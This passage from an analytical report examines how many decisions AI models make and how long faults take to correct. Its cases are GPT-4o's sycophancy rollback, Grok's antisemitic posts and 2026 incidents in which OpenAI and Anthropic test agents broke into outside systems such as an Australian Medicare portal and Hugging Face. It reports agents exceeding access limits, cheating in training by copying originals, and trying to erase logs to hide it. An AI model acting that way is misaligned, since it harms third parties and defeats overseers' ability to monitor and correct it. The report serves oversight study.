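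The API processed 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, or about 850 trillion that month, roughly a quarter of the total across all Google products. Search, the Gemini app and Google's other services presumably account for the rest, and Google has not published how that work is divided among model versions.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Pichai describing the October figure as more than four times that of a year earlier. The number of decisions may have grown much less. If the average request had lengthened from 3,700 tokens to about 17,000, Google would have been answering about 2.7 billion API requests a day in October 2026, the same as in August 2025. With an average of 10,000 tokens, it would have been answering 4.6 billion.

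Newer versions seem to carry more traffic than the ones they replace. According to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Gemini 3 Pro processes three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the increase may come from longer requests. If the number of requests is rising too, a fault in a new release could affect more decisions than one in the release before, even if Google keeps to the same schedule.

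For ChatGPT, the number of messages would be more useful, because people mostly send it short questions, but the latest figure OpenAI has given to journalists is the number of users. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports over 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from over 900 million in February. The number of messages has probably grown faster, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (30 June 2026) found that people use the product more often over time.

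If each weekly user sends 20 messages, which is only an assumption, ChatGPT receives 24 billion a week, or about 3.4 billion a day. OpenAI divides these messages among several models, with different ones for free users and subscribers. A version that handled a quarter of them would answer about 57 billion in 67 days, the average time between OpenAI's top releases.

Message counts understate the number of decisions made by agents. In December OpenAI extended Dots, an agent that uses a computer and connected apps on a person's behalf, to more of its subscribers. Someone can ask Dots in one message to watch a product's price for a month, and it may make hundreds of tool calls before the person sends another message.

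## Anthropic's sample of a million agent tool calls

Request counts like Neon's don't measure how much each request matters. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, estimates how often agents take irreversible actions and how often a person is watching. This section counts each tool call as one decision.

### How Anthropic took the sample

Anthropic counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Its first source was the public API, where thousands of customers run agents they built themselves. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from this traffic. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same piece of work, so it judged each call separately, using the system prompt and conversation history that came with it.

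The second source was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish, but almost all the work is software development.

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the customers' data, so they had Claude rate the calls. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means a mistake would have no consequences and 10 means it could do substantial harm. It also scored autonomy, from following explicit instructions to working independently. Finally, it judged whether the agent had any safeguards (such as restricted permissions), whether a person was involved, and whether the action was irreversible.

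| Claude's judgement | Share of sampled calls | Equivalent in a billion calls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard | 80% | 800 million |
| A person is involved in some way | 73% | 730 million |
| The action is irreversible | 0.8% | 8 million |

Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. This probably helps explain the low share of irreversible calls. A programming agent spends most of its time reading files, editing text and running tests, and programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code.

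People were less involved in complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

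The post doesn't report how many of the irreversible calls had no human involved. If the overall rate of 27% applied to them, about 2.2 million of every billion calls would be irreversible and have no human involved. The true number could be much lower if agents usually ask before taking an irreversible action, or higher if many of these calls come from automated systems that email customers.

### Why a small share can be a large number

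A rate of 0.8% is one irreversible action in every 125 tool calls. This is rare for one user, but a single model version serves many users. Suppose a quarter of the 8 billion to 80 billion requests that Neon may handle before its successor arrives are tool calls, and that the rate in Anthropic's sample also applies to Google's customers. Neon would then take between 16 million and 160 million irreversible actions with the same weights.

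Most of these irreversible actions would be minor. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, and it rated the vast majority of all calls as low-risk. An email with the wrong delivery date can't be unsent, but a second email can correct the mistake.

The irreversible share is a poor measure of Christiano's ρ, the most harm that one decision can do. Suppose two companies' agents each make a billion calls, 0.8% of them irreversible. At the first company, every irreversible call is an email that can cost at most 10 cents. The second company's irreversible calls are the same, except that one is a $50 million bank transfer. The two companies have the same irreversible share, but ρ is 500 million times as large at the second.

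A sample of a million calls is also too small to find the worst actions reliably. If agents do something disastrous once in ten million calls, they do it about 100 times in a billion, but Anthropic's sample has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. A case in the sample might still not show up in the published results, because Anthropic averages risk scores over groups of similar calls and, to protect privacy, leaves out groups with too few calls or customers.

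Averages also hide extremes within the groups. The group of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, though it could still include a few enormous trades among thousands of small ones. One of the highest-risk groups, at 6.0, consisted of calls that planted hidden code to steal API keys, the credentials that give software access to a service.

### How far to trust the figures

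Claude rated only 0.8% of the calls irreversible, so modest rating errors could change that share a lot. If Claude missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%, or 16 million in a billion. If it wrongly flagged one reversible call in 200, about 5 million of the 8 million calls flagged per billion would be mistakes. These error rates are invented, but they show why 0.8% is better read as "around one percent, perhaps less" than as a precise measurement.

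Claude's ratings tend to overstate human involvement. When Anthropic checked them by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes saw one where there was none. A conversation may contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, as when an agent moderates comments on a website. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates may still miss some involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

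Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic can't tell whether a trade that Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. If so, the sample makes agent use look more dangerous than it is.

Judging calls one at a time probably has the opposite effect. If an agent deletes an old backup in the morning and the live database in the afternoon, the first deletion looks like tidying up, and Claude would rate it without knowing about the second.

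The sample also gives most weight to agents that make many calls. If an agent edits 99 files and then sends an email, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but the task can't be fully undone. The share per call is the right figure for estimating the number of irreversible calls, but it understates how many tasks include an irreversible step.

The data come only from Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents that run on other companies' models may do different work under different supervision.

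### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic measured how long each turn in Claude Code lasted, from when Claude started working to when it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

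It then fell somewhat. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

The rise was smooth, but if better models had been the only cause, it should have jumped when Anthropic released new ones. Anthropic thinks users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks. The harm a model can do may therefore grow between releases even though its weights are frozen.

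People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Claude also stops by itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

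Interrupting an agent works well for mistakes that the user can undo, but it usually comes too late for the others. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls consulting a person only after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". An interruption also corrects the agent only in that session and leaves the model unchanged.

### Measurements since February

Anthropic does not appear to have repeated the API sample, and no other developer seems to have published the share of agent actions that are irreversible, so it is unknown whether the 0.8% figure has changed. The evidence on supervision is better, and most of it suggests that people now check fewer individual actions.

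*Shall We Approve?* (2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, but they seem to have treated individual requests as a formality. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

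Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. This may exaggerate how careless real users are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check in place of human approval. Even so, a call can be counted as having "a person involved" when nobody thought about it.

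Anthropic made that automatic check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August, and began extending it to most of its Claude apps in late October. In these sessions, a separate program reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. By the February study's definitions, an agent in auto mode would still have a safeguard, but often no person in the loop. The gap between the 80% and 73% figures may have widened since, at least for Anthropic's own products.

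Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which probably has the least supervision.

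OpenAI has published comparable data on Codex, its own agent for coding and office work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, because the total includes the time of every agent working in parallel. OpenAI's staff are unusually heavy users, and about two thirds of outside customers never ran two agents at once during a week in June.

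But those customers were handing over bigger jobs. The share of individual users who sent Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. An automated classifier estimated these times, which measure the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent ran.

Agents that run for a long time don't always go long without human involvement. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports a study of Anthropic's own staff in which agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees by August 2026. But the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

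Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined Claude Code records with data from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The median session lasted one minute, and the longest 0.1% ran for over an hour. These durations are close to Anthropic's, although Anthropic measured turns and a session can contain several.

In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked instead at the tools developers give their agents. He collected 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. He estimated use from download counts, which were available for about a fifth of the programs that supply these tools. Tools that change something, rather than reading or analysing data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

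This doesn't contradict the 0.8%, because editing a file counts as a change and is usually easy to reverse. Downloads also show what developers install, which may differ from what their agents do. Stein found that most of the action tools support medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. If agents spread from programming into payments, the share of irreversible actions could rise without any change in the models.

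How closely people supervise an agent may depend more on the person than on the task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a November study of developers who use coding agents, found that the freedom they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. The rest may have no record to consult when something goes wrong, or to send to the model's developer for training.

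## The GPT-4o update that was withdrawn in days

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within five days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Companies rarely reveal this much about how they change a deployed model and what they do when a change goes wrong. In this case, one decision is one reply to a user.

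### Five updates in a year

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. Each involved new post-training, so users received a new set of weights under the same name. OpenAI's release notes list six GPT-4o updates, on 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024, and on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. OpenAI doesn't specify which five it counts as major. The gaps between the six updates average 51 days, and the last gap was 29 days.

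Users often learned little about what had changed. In the August 2024 entry, OpenAI reported that users tended to prefer the new replies, but admitted that it couldn't yet describe exactly how they differed from the old ones.

OpenAI's researchers test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine the promising ones into a single updated model. The reward in the reinforcement learning stage combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models), and whether users like it. Changing the weight of each signal changes the resulting model.

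### The checks before release

OpenAI described four kinds of check that a new version of GPT-4o had to go through:

- **Offline evaluations.** OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- **Expert testing.** Experienced staff talked to the model at length to see whether anything felt wrong. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks".
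- **Safety evaluations.** These could block a release, but they mostly covered harm caused by malicious users, along with answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured deception and made-up facts, mainly to track progress. The most capable models had extra tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- **A/B tests.** A small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI compared how often each group pressed thumbs up or thumbs down, which answers people preferred side by side, and how much they used the product.

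*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI tested candidates for the April update to GPT-4o. Engineers built many versions and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The clear winner was a version known inside the company as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

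### A reward signal from thumbs up and thumbs down

HH combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT stores about a person from earlier conversations), as well as more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people give to ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users, like the human raters, tend to reward agreement and praise.

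OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when researchers tested it alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone shares a weak business plan. The main signal scores a candid reply 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 5, while users' approval scores the candid reply 6 and the flattering one 9. Three training changes each shift 20 percentage points of weight from the main signal to approval.

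| Weight on main signal | Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 60% | 40% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 60% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

After one or two changes, the candid reply still scores higher, so reinforcement learning keeps favouring it. After the third, the flattering reply scores higher, and training pushes the model towards it in every similar conversation. A researcher who tested any one change alone would have seen no problem.

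OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the assessment directly. It also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH afterwards concluded more firmly that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

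Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers. The thumbs data therefore probably strengthened a pressure that was already there.

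This was a slow form of learning from deployment, because the thumbs ratings came from people using earlier versions of the product. Christiano's argument depends on scores that measure what people want on reflection, and a thumbs up mostly records whether they enjoyed the reply. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

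### Why the checks passed it

HH did well in offline evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of the release process. Its Model Spec already discouraged flattery. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

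The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured whether users liked the model, which the training had just rewarded. A flattering model tends to do well in both training and testing, so the good result added little independent evidence. A short test would also miss harm that builds up over weeks, such as a person coming to depend on a chatbot that always agrees.

The only remaining check was the expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The decision was understandable at the time, because testers' hunches must often be wrong, and a company that delayed every update over one would release few improvements. The mistake was to treat the numbers as evidence about a quality they didn't measure.

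It is less clear how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never became a formal test result, but the employees' account makes the oversight harder to excuse.

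### Five days in April

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | All users have it; the release notes mention "subtle changes" to how the model responds |
| Saturday 26 April | By now Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has admitted that the model "glazes too much" (flatters people) |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
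| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version by morning and paying users by the end of the day |

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's second post. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds Altman's remarks and the order in which users got the old version back. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* confirms that the rollback had reached everyone by late Tuesday.

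The correction lag is the time from the first bad output until the company stops the behaviour. Here it was about five days, from Thursday to Tuesday. The rollback took about 24 hours, because OpenAI moved traffic gradually to keep the service stable. OpenAI spent the other four days releasing the update, noticing the fault and deciding what to do. It said the new system prompt removed "much of the negative impact" from Sunday night onward. That would shorten the worst period to a little over three days, but OpenAI published no measurement of the effect.

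Between 300 million and 500 million people probably received at least one reply from the update, not counting those who used other companies' products built on the alias that points to ChatGPT's newest version of GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each had used it on one random day a week, the update would have reached about 357 million of them in five days. Many people use ChatGPT more often, which raises the number, but some chose other models, and not everyone had the update on the first and last days.

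At the 20 messages per user per week assumed earlier, ChatGPT would have sent about 7 billion replies in those five days. If one reply in a thousand encouraged a bad decision, that would be about 7 million cases.

Most of these replies were surely harmless. One user asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". But if someone had asked seriously and spent their savings on the café, they would not have got the money back when OpenAI restored the old model. OpenAI also listed worse effects than flattery, including fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

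The fault was also unusually easy to notice because it affected the tone of ordinary conversations. Thousands of people could see it on the first day and post examples. A fault in one reply in 100,000 would have occurred about 71,000 times in the same five days, but most people affected would have seen it once and had no reason to suspect a pattern.

### Withdrawing an update and training a better model

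A rollback is quick because the company already has the earlier version's weights. But the result is no better than that version, and GPT-4o's earlier version had its own problems. OpenAI went back to the March update, known internally as GG. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic, and in March company leaders had begun receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

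OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the restored version. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts affect a model's replies less than post-training does. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, similarly argued during the rollback that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights, and a company can't simply switch it off with instructions.

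To reduce sycophancy itself, OpenAI had to train against it. For GPT-5, it scored the model's replies in conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

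These figures come from OpenAI alone, and they may slightly overstate GPT-5's performance because the company had trained the model to do well on a similar score. But Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 100 days after it finished the rollback. At the same assumed rate of use, ChatGPT would have sent about 143 billion replies in that time, 20 times as many as during the five days in April. Some of them came from other models, and the restored GPT-4o was less sycophantic than HH, but the comparison with GPT-5 suggests that much of the sycophancy remained. The replies sent over those 100 days are a closer measure of Christiano's latency k than those sent over the five days.

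The longer period also matters because some of the harm was severe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters describe the trouble as lasting through the spring and summer, so five days in April can't account for all of it. They don't claim that the chatbot was the only cause. OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so its monitoring would not have revealed most of these cases.

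Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### What OpenAI changed

The most important change OpenAI announced was that bad behaviour, including deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, could now block a release in the way that other safety problems did. It promised to act on testers' impressions or rough measurements even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said that it would:

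- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other evaluations
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- in some cases let volunteers try a model before its wider release
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations

The first promise matters most, because it would have changed the decision in April. It is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, since they rarely learn when OpenAI blocks a release. The promise about communication is easier to check. On 12 May 2025, OpenAI announced a small edit to GPT-4o's instructions about when to generate images, which it might not have mentioned before. In June it listed limitations for o3-pro, a reasoning model, and for an update to ChatGPT's voice mode. But the release notes for the everyday chat model in February and March 2026 describe only improvements, although OpenAI may list the drawbacks elsewhere.

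OpenAI seems to have become quicker to act on warning signs from its own systems. In June 2025, for example, automated monitoring led it to withdraw a version of o4-mini. But it was still updating GPT-6 to reduce flattery in October 2026. Commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That goal gives OpenAI a continuing reason to trust A/B tests that show people coming back.

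### Grok and the sixteen hours

A model's behavior can change suddenly without any training, as happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. People on the social network X can summon Grok by typing "@grok" in a post. In July 2025 it began posting antisemitic comments and praising Hitler.

xAI published its explanation on X, and a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces the full text. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the software that prepares requests for the bot. By accident, this added a set of old instructions to every request. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and removed lines from the instructions experimentally to find the ones responsible. They blamed three, which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human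 and keep the exchange engaging. Together these led the bot to go along with hateful threads instead of refusing.

xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July. That is 16 hours and 13 minutes after the change, which agrees with the 16 hours xAI gave. It then deleted the instructions, ran the bot on simulations of the threads that had provoked the bad replies, and added monitoring and checks before release.

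xAI made its correction in about a seventh of the time OpenAI took. It was faster partly because it took the bot offline, whereas OpenAI kept ChatGPT running and moved hundreds of millions of people to another version. The episode also showed a gap in xAI's testing. The company said it extensively tests each new model before putting it into the bot, but this time the change was to the text placed in front of the model, not the model itself.

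xAI stated that the cause was independent of the underlying model, and added that the fault affected none of its other services that use Grok. This is good evidence that the instructions triggered the behaviour. It doesn't rule out a contribution from the weights. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had separately changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

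Musk's explanation and xAI's can both be right if the model picked up the tendency in training and the old instructions brought it out. In that case, deleting the instructions ended the incident on X but left the tendency in the weights, and another careless instruction could bring it out again until xAI trained a new model.

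## Agent incidents of 2026 that came to light late

Many people could read GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts, so both faults were noticed within a few days. An agent's misbehaviour may be recorded only in a log of tool calls that nobody has a reason to open. In that case, most of the correction lag is the time before anyone notices.

In three cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, agents got into other organisations' computers without permission. All the agents were in tests or training, not working for customers, although the companies also sold two of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7.

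| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What was running | Training and evaluation of an unreleased model | Cybersecurity tests of an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity tests of Claude models, including Opus 4.7 |
| Act | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| Developer's discovery | By 12 August | 19 and 20 July | By 30 July |
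| Disclosure | 10 September to the government, 24 September to the public | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July |
| First response | Australia took the portal offline on 15 September | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training, as it announced on 31 August |

The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on e-mails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. The news agency Anadolu reported Anthropic's disclosure in July.

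### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding the figure, it got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

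An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal while working on a question about skin medicines, and neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed at the time. OpenAI found the incident only because the attack on Hugging Face in July led it to review earlier training and evaluation runs. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

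The portal went offline 88 days after the break-in, counting by Australian dates. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what had happened and another 29 to tell Services Australia. It e-mailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency opened the message a day and a half later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and shut the portal that evening, five days after OpenAI's e-mail.

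OpenAI's first account also seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI said in its e-mail that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) on 28 September, and according to IT-Online's account of that statement, the model retrieved credentials, among other things. By then, the agency had classed the incident as low-impact.

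### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected and stopped the attack on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents were probably responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. The agents had first extracted private data from Hugging Face more than eight days before the alert. The alert concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI that day. OpenAI connected this activity to the earlier extraction on 20 July, by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

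OpenAI had seen earlier signs that its agents were exceeding their limits:

- Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

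About 55 days passed between the first of these signs and the link to Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response did not see their significance at the time. The decision of 27 June is more understandable than it looks, because a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce activity that resembles an attack. Stopping that run might not have prevented the later break-in, since agents in several separate runs took part.

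The delay also affected what the model learned. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model during the weeks when agents had unintended access to the internet and to each other's messages. Its later review found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. Instead, it obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result.

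As with the refund shop's satisfaction scores, more frequent retraining would not have helped, because the scoring did not detect the cheating.

### Searching old runs for other incidents

The search that found the Medicare break-in covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company was checking its agents' testing as far back as November 2025. OpenAI says this work costs over $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

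More cases have come to light as the search has continued. IT-Online's report of 29 September lists four Australian bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents had used in unintended ways, though the material downloaded from one of them appears to have been public. By 10 October, OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth site, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic told the same hearing that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. That finding is reassuring about Australia, but it doesn't cover other countries or private companies.

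Models may also have tampered with the records that reviewers use. In some tests, OpenAI's models tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating. They described these attempts openly in their written reasoning, which is one reason OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of that reasoning. Such monitoring would be much less useful with a model that didn't write down its intentions.

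OpenAI could search these runs months later because they were its own and it had kept the records. A developer may not be able to search customers' traffic in the same way. If it deletes business records after 30 days, it can't begin a review on 12 August and find what a customer's agent did on 18 June. The customer might have kept a log, though the November study of coding agents suggests that few do.

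Since the summer, OpenAI has promised to report incidents faster. An 18 September e-mail from an Australian official cites news reports that the company would publish incidents ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The earlier e-mail about Medicare took about 20 business days and went only to the agency concerned.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately in future, because "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory breach reporting. The Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027, and Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the case for it.

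Faster reporting would have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to contact Services Australia, but not the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the incident.

### What the developers changed

The developers responded mainly by stopping work, restricting what agents could reach and watching them more closely.

OpenAI's most direct measure was to withdraw the unreleased model that had driven most of the Hugging Face attack. It reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down by 23 July, and it locked away the weights. On 25 July, it also stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. OpenAI (2026) described the model as a research prototype that it had never planned to release. Although the model had no outside customers and ran on computers OpenAI controlled, the company found another checkpoint from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July,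 six days after the reported shutdown.

In August, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, Axios reported that month. In September, it paused training and evaluation involving tools for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. A pause prevents further harmful tool calls by the models it covers. The pause doesn't affect a released model that customers are using, and may delay its replacement.

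OpenAI also restricted its research systems, where agents can no longer reach the live internet and instead receive stored copies of web pages. This greatly reduces ρ during training, since an agent can't break into a website through a stored copy. It may also make training less like deployment, where customers often give agents access to the real web, so a model's behaviour on stored pages may not carry over.

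OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the Medicare activity and called staff for urgent review. This is weak evidence that they would detect different kinds of incidents, because companies usually adjust their monitors after an incident so that they would have caught it. OpenAI also reports that the automatic reviewer from its products, when run on records of the Hugging Face attack, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

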